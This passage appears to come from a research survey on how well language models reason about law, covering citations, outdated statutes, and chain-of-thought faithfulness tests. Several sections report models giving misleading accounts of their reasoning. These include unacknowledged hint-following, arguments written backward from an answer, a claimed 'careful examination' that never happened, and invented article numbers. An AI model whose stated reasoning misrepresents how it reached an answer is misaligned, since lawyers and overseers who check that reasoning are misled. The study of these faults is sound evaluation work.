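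| Model and reasoning effort | Correct when the old law governs | Correct when the new law governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, high | 49.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 62.0% |

Random guessing would give 25%, so scores of 0% and 5% suggest a consistent mistake. More reasoning helped a great deal, but every model did worse when the old law governed. The task was easier than it would be in practice, because the questions included the fact that the law had changed. On the other hand, only 8 of the 100 questions concern amended statutes, and the rest involve new precedents or constitutional rulings, whose effect on past events can be harder to work out.

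In a second CALRK-Bench task, the model sees a legal question with some statutes and must say whether answering it requires another statute. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5 was right 97.3% of the time when the statutes were sufficient and 65.1% when some were missing. With minimal effort, its accuracy on the incomplete sets rose to 71.7%. Jung and colleagues suspect that a model that reasons longer fills the gap from memory and does not notice that the supplied law is incomplete. The 279 questions in this task come from only 22 legal consultations, so the percentages reflect few distinct problems.

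A new version of a statute can change the answer or leave it as it was. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gives examples of both from Thai court decisions. In a 2014 case, a woman claimed her dead sister's lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because the statute did not include siblings among the relatives who could inherit. Parliament added siblings in 2015, so a model that relies on today's text gives the wrong answer. In another 2014 case, a divorced couple disputed two plots of land. The law then divided marital property equally between "the man and the woman", and since 2025 it has divided it equally between the spouses. A model that relies on today's text still gets the right answer, but from wording that was not yet law. The section number is the same in both versions, so a program that compares section numbers accepts either.

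To measure the effect, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the correct sections of the law, either as they stood at the time of the decision or as they stand today. Three judge models graded the answers on the Thai bar examiners' scale of 0 to 10, which scores the verdict and the reasoning together. A right verdict with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point, while a wrong verdict with good reasoning earns 2 to 4.

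With today's text, the models scored an average of 0.25 points lower where Parliament had amended the law and 0.79 points lower where the old law had been repealed. Among the amendment items, average scores fell on the 428 where the rule itself had changed but not on the 331 where only the wording had changed.

Giving the models the old text of the law instead of today's improved their reasoning more than their verdicts. Their agreement with the court rose by only 1.6 percentage points for amended law and 4.5 for repealed law. Among the answers that agreed with the court, however, the average score was 0.29 points higher for amended law and 0.95 higher for repealed law. Much of the harm from using today's text was therefore to the reasoning behind correct verdicts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 legal benchmarks. In 44 of them, at least some gold answers cite statutes, but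 none grades a model on which version of a statute it used.

### Right answers and missed statutes in Taiwan's bar exam

*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) measured how often models answer a legal question correctly without citing the provision that governs it. Liao took 240 four-option questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar exams and dropped two with defective text, leaving 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. Liao used two commercial solution manuals and the official database of Taiwan's laws to identify the correct option for each question and the provision that most directly supports it.

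Four models answered each question five times. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step but none to give citations, yet the models supplied many. In civil law, between 71% and 96% of responses named an article. A program counted a hit if a response cited the gold authority at least once, whatever else it cited. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all responses, except in the last column.

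| Model | Right, gold cited | Right, gold missed | Wrong, gold cited | Wrong, gold missed | Share of right answers that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal law** | | | | | |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 | 59.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 | 66.3 |
| **Civil law** | | | | | |
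| Qwen3.6 Flash | 41.1 | 33.6 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.4 | 32.7 | 3.7 | 59.2 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 | 40.5 | 5.6 | 51.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.2 | 63.1 | 2.7 | 26.0 | 88.5 |

In criminal law, 24.0% to 42.4% of each model's responses were right but did not cite the gold authority, and 15.2% to 21.7% were wrong but cited it. The last column gives the share of right answers that did not cite the gold authority. Gemma answered 64.0% of the criminal-law questions correctly (21.6 + 42.4), so its share was 66.3% (42.4 / 64.0). Across the four models, this share ranged from 34.9% to 66.3% in criminal law and from 45.0% to 95.2% in civil law.

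On the criminal-law questions, the models also cited the gold authority about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so citing it was no sign that a model would choose the right option. Llama cited it in 40% of both its right and its wrong answers, and Qwen in 65% of its right answers and 67% of its wrong ones.

Some of the right answers that missed the provision must be guesses. By the earlier formula for blind guessing, 57% of GPT-4o mini's right answers in civil law, where its accuracy was 37%, would be lucky guesses. The same calculation gives only 13% for Gemma, which missed the gold authority in 88.5% of its right answers, so blind guessing cannot explain most of those misses.

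Elimination is harder to rule out. A model can reach the right option by rejecting the other three, and may cite good law to reject them. The gold authority is the provision that supports the right option, so the program would count this as a miss even if every step were sound. Liao accepts that the rates may be lower for open questions.

A miss can also mean that the response cited nothing, which is different from relying on a false premise. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that two Thai examiners disagreed about an answer that reached the right conclusions without naming the decisive section, 1023/1. One objected to the omission, while the other found the section implicit in the candidate's answer.

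Liao separates misses with no citation from misses that cite only other provisions. In criminal law, these account for 15.3 and 27.1 points of Gemma's 42.4%, and the figures for GPT-4o mini are 2.5 and 24.5. If only the second kind counts, the miss rate among right answers in criminal law falls to between 32% and 55%, which is still high.

A model that cites the wrong article number may still have stated the governing rule correctly, but Liao's program reads only the citation. This probably happened often, because the models knew few of the numbers. Liao gave them the facts of each civil-law question without the answer options and asked for up to three governing provisions. Three of the models named the right provision for only 5% to 7% of the questions, and Qwen named it for 42%. On the questions where Qwen named it, 23% of its correct answers to the original questions did not cite the gold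 authority, compared with 64% on the other questions.

The gold authority for one civil-law question is Article 1146 of the Civil Code. Gemma chose the right option in all five runs, but none of its 15 citations was to Article 1146, and most pairs of runs had no citation in common. A model applying one particular wrong rule would probably cite the same article each time, so it seems more likely that Gemma reached the answer some other way and made up article numbers to suit it.

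Liao then added one sentence to the civil-law prompt, telling the models they could reason without naming an article if they were unsure of its number.

| Model | Responses naming an article, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 96.4% → 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.7% → 4.9% | 37.1% → 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% → 5.1% | 42.5% → 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.7% → 5.3% | 71.3% → 71.5% |

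Citations fell sharply while accuracy hardly moved, so the models did not need to cite an article number to choose an option, though they may still have used the rule behind it. After the change, 86% of the responses from Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o mini still referred to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". To test separately whether an authority influences the verdict, researchers can swap it for another.

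*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models to recall the American precedents that a court had cited in a real opinion, and no model scored above 7 out of 100. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced confident fabrications but did not make the citations more accurate.

Liao's figures therefore show how often someone who looked up a model's citations would fail to find the main provision behind a right answer. They don't give the share of right answers that rest on the wrong law. But citations that don't lead to the main provision are a serious fault for a lawyer who has to verify the answer, even if the model applied the right rule.

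### Misreading the right law

Counting citations cannot show whether a model understood the law it cited. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) studied this understanding with 175 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on American civil procedure, each accompanied by the relevant rules, precedents and exceptions. Because the models did not have to recall the law, most of their mistakes would come from misreading or misapplying the material they were given.

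Mishra and colleagues treat each step before the final answer as a premise and look for three kinds of error in it:

- **Misinterpretation:** the model misunderstands, omits or misapplies part of the law or the question.
- **Irrelevant premise:** the step does not help to answer the question, even if it is true.
- **Factual hallucination:** the step contradicts the facts of the case or invents new ones.

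They then classify the conclusion as right or wrong and record whether it came from false or incomplete premises. Another category covers responses that choose the right letter but misstate the option it stands for.

Two scores follow from these labels. Soundness is the share of premises without an error:

$$S = \frac{\text{premises without an error}}{\text{all premises}}$$

Correctness is 1 if the final answer is right and no premise contains an error, and 0 otherwise. If a model misreads a rule in one of its five premises but still picks the right option, its soundness is 0.8 and its correctness is 0.

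GPT-4o graded the responses of five models, including its own. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Model | Soundness | Accuracy | Correctness | Right answers with a flagged error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.623 | 0.371 | 0.131 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.493 | 0.451 | 0.137 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.607 | 0.417 | 0.217 | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.417 | 42% |
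| GPT-4o | 0.784 | 0.737 | 0.445 | 40% |

Most premises were sound, partly because many only repeated the supplied text. The errors were concentrated where the model had to draw its own inferences. About 96% of the responses that reached a conclusion from false premises contained at least one misinterpretation.

The rates in the last column are probably too high. Human graders scored 120 responses, 30 from each of the four models other than GPT-4o. They found errors in about 15 of the 49 right answers (31%), whereas the automatic grader found errors in 54% of the same models' right answers on the full set of questions. (The study's separate list of errors implies a slightly lower human figure, 13 of 48.) For GPT-4 Turbo, the human graders found errors in about 3 of 18 right answers. The automatic grader also faulted 4 of the 16 GPT-4 Turbo responses that the human graders considered free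 of error. Such false alarms strongly affect the correctness score, because a single flagged premise reduces it to 0.

One of the study's examples shows how doubtful a flagged error can be. Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and may or may not stay afterwards. In American law, a person's domicile is the place where they live and intend to remain indefinitely, and having no definite plan to leave counts as that intent. The model correctly concluded that Marla is domiciled in Colorado, but one of its premises described her intent as "somewhat ambiguous". The grader called this a misinterpretation, although Mishra and colleagues describe her plans as ambiguous elsewhere in the paper. The model's final step applied the right test, and a law teacher might well have accepted the whole argument.

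### Evidence from stronger models

None of the Taiwan models was a frontier model, as Liao acknowledges, and the models in the civil-procedure study are older still. Liao's results give some reason to expect stronger models to do better, because Qwen, the model with the broadest knowledge of statutes, missed the gold authority least often.

Stronger models can also check claims against a source well when given its text. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. The models had to classify each claim as supported, refuted or not addressed by the decision. Some false claims attributed the majority's holding to a dissenting judge, which tests the condition about status. The best models were right 97% of the time, although models were generally worse at detecting missing support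 than direct contradiction.

Applying the law to a set of facts remains harder. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked 33 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, both released in 2026, on 500 of their Thai questions. The best model averaged 7.78 out of 10 when it had a tool for searching the law in force at the time of each case. On the examiners' scale, a right verdict with good reasoning earns 7 or 8. But the average combines verdicts and reasoning, so it does not show how many right verdicts relied on the wrong provision.

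*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) assessed GPT-5.4's reasoning separately from its verdicts. The model predicted the outcome of 22 recent free-speech cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and three law students compared its analysis with the court's. It was right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, while always predicting a violation would have been right in 77%. Ratings of how fully the model carried out each step, on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged 4.27 when its prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. With so few cases and most ratings near the top of the scale, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The ratings also measure only how complete the analysis was, not whether the model used the wrong law.

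One of the cases does contain that kind of fault. The model had to decide whether authorities in Turkey had acted lawfully when they interfered with printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. Raina and colleagues report that the model gave weight to a lower court's finding that the interference was unlawful, although Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned that finding.

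## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model can cite the right law and apply it correctly without having reached its answer that way. In the Veterans Affairs example, an appeal filed on day 20 is in time under both the correct 60-day rule and the inapplicable 30-day rule, so a model can reach "yes" from either. It might also say "yes" only because the user mentioned that a lawyer thought so. The same correct answer can therefore come about in four ways:

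| | Faithful: the written argument led to the answer | Unfaithful: something else led to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The model applies the 60-day rule and concludes that the appeal is in time. | The model settles on "yes" because of the lawyer's opinion, then writes a flawless argument from the 60-day rule. |
| **Unsound** | The model applies the 30-day rule and concludes that the appeal is in time. | The model settles on "yes" because of the lawyer's opinion, then cites the 30-day rule in support. |

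The two responses with sound reasoning in the table could be identical word for word, so a reader could not tell them apart, but changing the question might reveal the difference. If the user had filed on day 75, a model that relied on the 60-day rule would change its answer to "no", while a model that relied on the lawyer's opinion would still answer "yes" and give a different argument. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the answer changes.

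Legal AI models sometimes write arguments backward from a known answer. *JPO* (2026) describes a method for training a model to predict criminal judgments, in which a teacher model sees the court's judgment while writing the example explanations. In early experiments the teacher started from the judgment and justified it. The researchers then instructed it to reason forward from the facts. To test the result, legal experts edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should change. A model trained on the forward explanations changed its prediction much more often.

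The researchers take this as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. It shows that the prediction responds to the facts, but the facts could affect the prediction directly rather than through the written reasoning. Testing whether the written reasoning influences the prediction requires changing that reasoning.

### Planted hints and edited traces

Researchers had tried both kinds of change by 2023. Turpin and colleagues changed the input. In one of their tests, described in *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the correct answer in a multiple-choice prompt was always option (a). Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) that such prompts can bias a model's answers without the cause appearing in its explanations.

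In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short, reworded it, replaced it with dots or inserted a mistake. The model's answer to one problem clearly depended on that reasoning. In the problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6% and, because that was not an option, chose 4.67%.

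That was not true of every task. On three sets of science questions, removing the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra problems. The model could already answer 82% to 96% of the science questions without written reasoning, but only 28% of the algebra problems, so written reasoning was less useful in science. Lanham and colleagues add that an explanation written after the decision can still be faithful. For example, a judge may decide first and then set out the true grounds.

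Planted hints remain a common test. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 cases in which 12 open models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of them, the models acknowledged the hint in neither the trace nor the final response. Such figures depend on how researchers detect acknowledgments. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a judge model classified 69.7% of responses as faithful, while another automatic method put the share at 82.6%.

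Where a hint appears also affects how often the trace acknowledges it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models cues about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. For answers that followed the preference, they checked whether the trace stated a decision to do so. All 15 models stated it less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. A legal assistant that reads a client's emails from a case folder receives them in much the same way as the models received the tool material. Gema and colleagues caution that their measure shows whether a trace reports an influence, not whether the trace produced the answer.

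### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are "no" and "yes". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question 99% of the time, reasoning in one response that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. But it also answered "no" to the second 63% of the time, arguing in one response that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

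A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model favored "yes" or "no" across the whole group of similar questions, and its errors were toward the answer it favored. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

Rewording a question may instead change which facts the model recalls, and the written reasoning may then accurately describe how the model used those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues can rule this out for only some of the pairs. In the typical model, the argument changed but the facts did not in 18% of the unfaithful pairs.

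They also found correct answers to university competition problems that relied on steps the model did not carry out. One problem asks for which n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfying 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upward. Its answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. When given the step in a new conversation, the same model labeled it invalid.

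Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a reasoning trace is more useful for rejecting an answer than for certifying it. A false premise is a reason to distrust the answer, but an argument with no visible errors doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer. They expect unfaithfulness to be harder to detect where several arguments are defensible, as they often are in law.

### Planting a flawed argument

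Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested whether models follow their own written reasoning, and included 1,082 multiple-choice legal questions among 7,186 problems. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers ran each model once normally and once with this argument at the start of its trace, as if the model had written it. They used only the items where the flawed argument opposed the position the model had originally taken. A model's reasoning on an item counts as faithful (RF = 1) if it meets three conditions:

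$$RF = \mathbf{1}\{\chi(o)=1 \ \text{and}\ \chi(o')=1 \ \text{and}\ \kappa(o,o')=1\}$$

Here o is the normal output and o′ is the output after the insertion. The consistency term χ is 1 if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same position, or if the model explains why it changed position. The influence term κ is 1 if the insertion changes the position supported by the model's later reasoning or its answer.

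Suppose that a model correctly says an appeal filed on day 45 against the Department of Veterans Affairs is in time, and the researchers insert an argument that the deadline was 30 days. There are three likely outcomes:

- The model accepts the argument and answers "too late". This is wrong but counts as faithful.
- The model accepts the argument and then answers "in time" without explanation. This is right but counts as unfaithful, because the answer contradicts the reasoning.
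- The model objects that 60 days apply when a federal agency is a party, and answers "in time". Taken literally, the formula counts this as unfaithful too, because neither the model's reasoning nor its answer has moved from its original position.

The third response is what a good lawyer would write, so a low score is not always a fault.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer were inconsistent after the insertion. The models were faithful on 70.2% of the legal items, compared with 28.1% in mathematics and 24.2% in programming. Han and colleagues suggest that a legal question allows several defensible lines of argument, so a model can continue from the inserted text without contradicting itself. In mathematics, it has to correct the error to finish, and it often does so silently.

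The legal figure is less reassuring than it looks because an output counts as faithful only if κ = 1. A flawed argument therefore moved the models from their original position on at least 70% of these items, and they followed it even when it was legally wrong.

Accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between the two, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) used a different measure on mathematics and multi-step questions and also found only weak or inconsistent links with correctness. Training on outcomes seems to affect faithfulness. When it was added after training on written solutions, faithfulness fell from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another.

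Han and colleagues could not reliably test closed commercial models this way, because the models' developers restrict editing of the trace. When the researchers put the flawed argument in the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

### Swapping the legal authority

For law, the most direct test changes the legal authority and keeps the facts the same. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran this test on seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters in *Cited but Not Consulted*. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The model is first asked whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It then gets the same facts with Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should probably find a violation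 of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

The researchers used four sets of legal tasks, and "authority" means something different in each. In the human-rights cases it is an article of the Convention. In the US Supreme Court cases it is a subject area, such as criminal procedure or economic activity, which the model has to identify. In the contract cases it is an obligation that a confidentiality agreement may or may not contain. In CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a US court decision and chooses which of five statements describes the holding of a cited precedent. For this set, the researchers changed only the precedent's name, to "Doe v. Roe".

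The prompt told the models to name the authority they relied on, and they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. This was easy in most of the tasks, because the question contained the authority and the models usually repeated it in their first sentence. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed after the swap. The figures in brackets cover only cases where the swap changed the correct answer.

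| Model | Human rights | Supreme Court | Contracts | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3 (48.1) | 43.3 (33.3) | 43.3 (66.7) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.0 (51.9) | 30.0 (36.7) | 48.3 (66.7) | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 (53.3) | 53.6 (51.7) | 48.0 (50.0) | 16.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7 (21.4) | 33.3 (46.7) | 50.0 (63.6) | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.7 (43.3) | 60.0 (66.7) | 43.3 (66.7) | 8.3 |
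| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.0 | 76.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Legal-Δ 14B | 33.3 | 70.0 | 43.3 (66.7) | 8.3 |

Verdicts changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of the human-rights and Supreme Court cases, and in 0% to 21.7% of the CaseHOLD cases. Neither the largest model nor Legal-Δ, a model trained for legal reasoning, was consistently more sensitive to the authority.

An unchanged verdict can be legitimate. If the facts violate neither Article 8 nor Article 3, the correct answer is "no violation" both times. In CaseHOLD, the rest of the excerpt may show what the precedent decided, and Sadhu and colleagues accept that the precedent's name may be redundant there. A human lawyer would often choose the same holding after the name is swapped, so the low CaseHOLD figures are weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

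The figures in brackets address this problem by covering only cases where the two correct answers differ. In these cases, a perfect model would always change its verdict, a model that ignored the authority and decided only from the facts would never change it, and a model that tossed a coin for each answer would change it half the time. On the human-rights and Supreme Court cases, the five models changed their verdicts between 21.4% and 66.7% of the time. An unchanged verdict means that one of the two answers is wrong, but the model may still have considered the authority and misapplied it. If a model answered each version correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, its verdict would change in only 68% of these cases (0.8² + 0.2²).

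The contract cases show why the subset matters. The two correct answers differ in 12 of the 30 contracts, so a perfect model would change its verdict in 40% of the full sample. The models changed theirs slightly too often, in 43% to 50%. For Qwen3 8B, the percentages work out to changes in 8 of the 12 verdicts that should have changed and 5 of the 18 that should not have, so its verdicts depended on the obligation, but not reliably.

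To measure how often verdicts change with any change to the prompt, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the human-rights question without changing its meaning. Across five models, the verdict changed in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases, compared with 31.0% to 58.6% when the article changed. Part of the apparent response to the article is therefore noise, though well under half for most models.

The researchers also tried a made-up legal authority, which changed the verdicts of two Qwen models more often than a real article did. They treat this as a sign that general instability may still explain some of the results. However, the made-up authority is an awkward baseline because nobody can violate a provision that does not exist. A careful model should therefore switch to "no violation" in the half of the sample where the court had found a violation.

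To test whether the model settled on a verdict before naming its authority, the researchers used its internal state at the end of each sentence to estimate which verdict it leaned toward. In the human-rights cases, they never found the verdict settled before the model first named its authority. But the method could hardly have detected this, because the model usually named the authority in its opening sentence, before the researchers made their first estimate.

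With only 30 cases per model and task, these figures are rough. The 31.0% for Qwen3 14B has a 95% confidence interval of 13.8% to 48.3%, and most differences between models could be due to chance. The results also come from fairly small open models that were instructed to name an authority, so they do not show how often leading models would ignore an authority they cited unprompted. Ignoring a cited authority is also a different problem from the citation mismatches in Taiwan's bar exam.

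In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a larger model, a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent, and found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner says that the AI "simply followed the law" and disregarded sympathy for the defendant. Their finding is compatible with the CaseHOLD result, because Posner and Saran changed whether precedent supported the decision under appeal, while Sadhu and colleagues changed only a precedent's name.

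### Adding expert help in stages

Another approach is to give the model increasing amounts of the correct analysis and see whether it keeps its answer. Calais, Santos and colleagues did this in *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, using 3,123 four-option questions from the Brazilian bar exam and 17 models. Law professors had written explanations of the answers for a preparation website, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted these into facts, issue, rules, application and conclusion. The researchers added the parts one at a time, giving the number of the relevant law in a separate stage before its content. The conclusion stated the legal result but not the letter of the correct option.

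| Model | Question only | Empty template | Facts and issue | Law's number | Rules | Application | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 95% | 95% | 94% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 78% | 73% | 74% | 74% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 67% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| Jurema 7B | 67% | 59% | 63% | 59% | 70% | 87% | 84% |

The number of the law hardly helped, while its content raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 21 points. These averages hide questions on which a model starts with the right answer and loses it after receiving more help. Calais and colleagues therefore define **Stable Accuracy** as the share of questions that the model answers correctly at every stage:

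$$\text{Stable Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\ \prod_{\ell=0}^{6} y_{q,\ell}$$

Here y is 1 if the model answers question q correctly at stage ℓ and 0 otherwise. The model gets no help at stage 0, and each of the six later stages adds some. If a model's results on four questions are 1111111, 0001111, 0111011 and 1110111, it has two right answers at the first stage and four at the last. Its Stable Accuracy is 25%, because it answers only the first question correctly at every stage.

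Two further measures describe the path. Errors-to-Success is the stage of the first right answer, which is 0, 3, 1 and 0 for these four questions. Success-to-Errors is the number of stages from the first right answer to the next wrong one, or 0 if there is none, which gives 0, 0, 3 and 3. The researchers interpret low values as stable, but a model that gives a wrong answer again after one stage has a Success-to-Errors of 1, so it looks more stable than a model that does so after three.

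For mid-sized models, Stable Accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower than ordinary accuracy. GPT-5.2 usually answered correctly at once and kept its answer. With high reasoning effort, it averaged 0.13 on Errors-to-Success and 0.11 on Success-to-Errors, compared with 1.15 and 1.05 for Jurema, a small model specialized in Brazilian law.

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right seven times. A model that was right 90% of the time at each stage, with independent errors, would have a Stable Accuracy of 48%. Calais and colleagues checked in two ways that the instability was not just random variation. First, they took a majority vote over three runs with the options in a different order, which made the relapses only slightly rarer. Second, they shuffled the results between questions at each stage, and Stable Accuracy collapsed. They take this as a sign that the metric detects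 coherent reasoning. But shuffling also mixes easy questions with hard ones, so Stable Accuracy would collapse even if a model merely found the same questions easy at every stage.

It is harder to tell whether a relapse reveals unsound reasoning. Some relapses clearly involve legal errors. After receiving the number of the right law, Jurema generated the claim that a judge could not reduce an excessive contractual penalty, although Article 413 of Brazil's Civil Code allows it. But the format alone also has an effect, since the empty template contains no legal content and still lowered Jurema's accuracy by 8 points and GPT-5 mini's by 5. Calais and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the combination of model, prompt and stages. Testing a reworded version of each stage, like the reworded question in the human-rights test, would help separate errors in reasoning from effects of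 the format.

A high Stable Accuracy score is ambiguous too, because it depends only on which options the model chose. A model that had memorized the answers to these public exams could keep every one through all seven stages, whatever reasoning it wrote.

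## Ways to score a chain of reasoning step by step

Stable Accuracy depends only on which options a model chooses. To grade the argument a model writes, a benchmark has to divide it into steps, judge each one and combine the judgments. Take a response to the Veterans Affairs question, where the user filed an appeal on day 20. Suppose that a grader scores each step from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be valid:

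| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. The user lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. | 0.99 |
| 2. Rule 4(a)(1) sets the deadline for an appeal. | 0.95 |
| 3. The deadline is 30 days. | 0.40 |
| 4. The user filed on day 20, with 10 days to spare. | 0.90 |
| 5. The appeal is in time. | 0.98 |

The conclusion is right, but step 3 is false because the user has 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Whether the response passes depends on what counts as a step, what the grader may assume, whether there is a reference solution, and how the step scores are combined.

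### What counts as a step

The simplest way to find the steps is to rely on layout. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to put each step on a new line. *EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) looks for labels such as "Step 1".

Line breaks are a less reliable guide to where steps begin and end when the solutions come from many models. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProcessBench* that some solutions had so many blank lines that the pieces were logically incomplete, while others packed several inferences into one long paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had the model Qwen2.5-72B divide the text again. It altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and they dropped any whose final answer changed.

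The score depends on how the reasoning is divided into steps. If the model had spread step 1 over three true sentences, the share of valid steps would rise from 80% (4 of 5) to 86% (6 of 7), although the argument would be no better. When one step merges a true fact with a false rule, as in "The user filed on day 20, within the 30-day deadline," the grader has to give both the same mark.

### Judging a step alone or with its premises

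Step 4 follows from step 3, since day 20 of a 30-day period leaves 10 days. But step 4 is false in this case because the user had 40 days left. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in algebra. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the later steps may be valid algebra and still use the wrong value.

One option is to accept the earlier steps as given and check only whether the new one follows from them, in which case step 4 passes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a grading prompt that requires the judge model to fail any step that relies on an earlier wrong one. Steps 3, 4 and 5 then fail, and the share of valid steps drops from 80% to 40%. Lightman and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues avoid the choice by having their annotators stop at the first error.

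*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally defines correct steps so that a solution's answer is right if and only if every step is correct. A step is therefore correct whenever at least one solution with the right answer contains it. This definition is convenient for a proof, but it rules out the possibility of a right answer reached through faulty reasoning. The false 30-day deadline in the response above would count as a correct step, because that response ends in the right answer.

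### With or without a reference solution

A reference solution helps graders who might not solve the problem themselves. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated over competition problems when they were unsure of the right approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. However, a reference usually shows only one way to solve the problem, and a response may use another.

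*ROSCOE* (2022), a suite of automatic scores for written reasoning, includes measures of both types. Its score for missing steps needs a reference solution, while its reference-free scores compare the steps with the question and with one another. A program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the lists are. A chain scores well on faithfulness, in ROSCOE's sense, if its steps stay close to the content of the question. The informativeness score also counts how much of the question the steps use.

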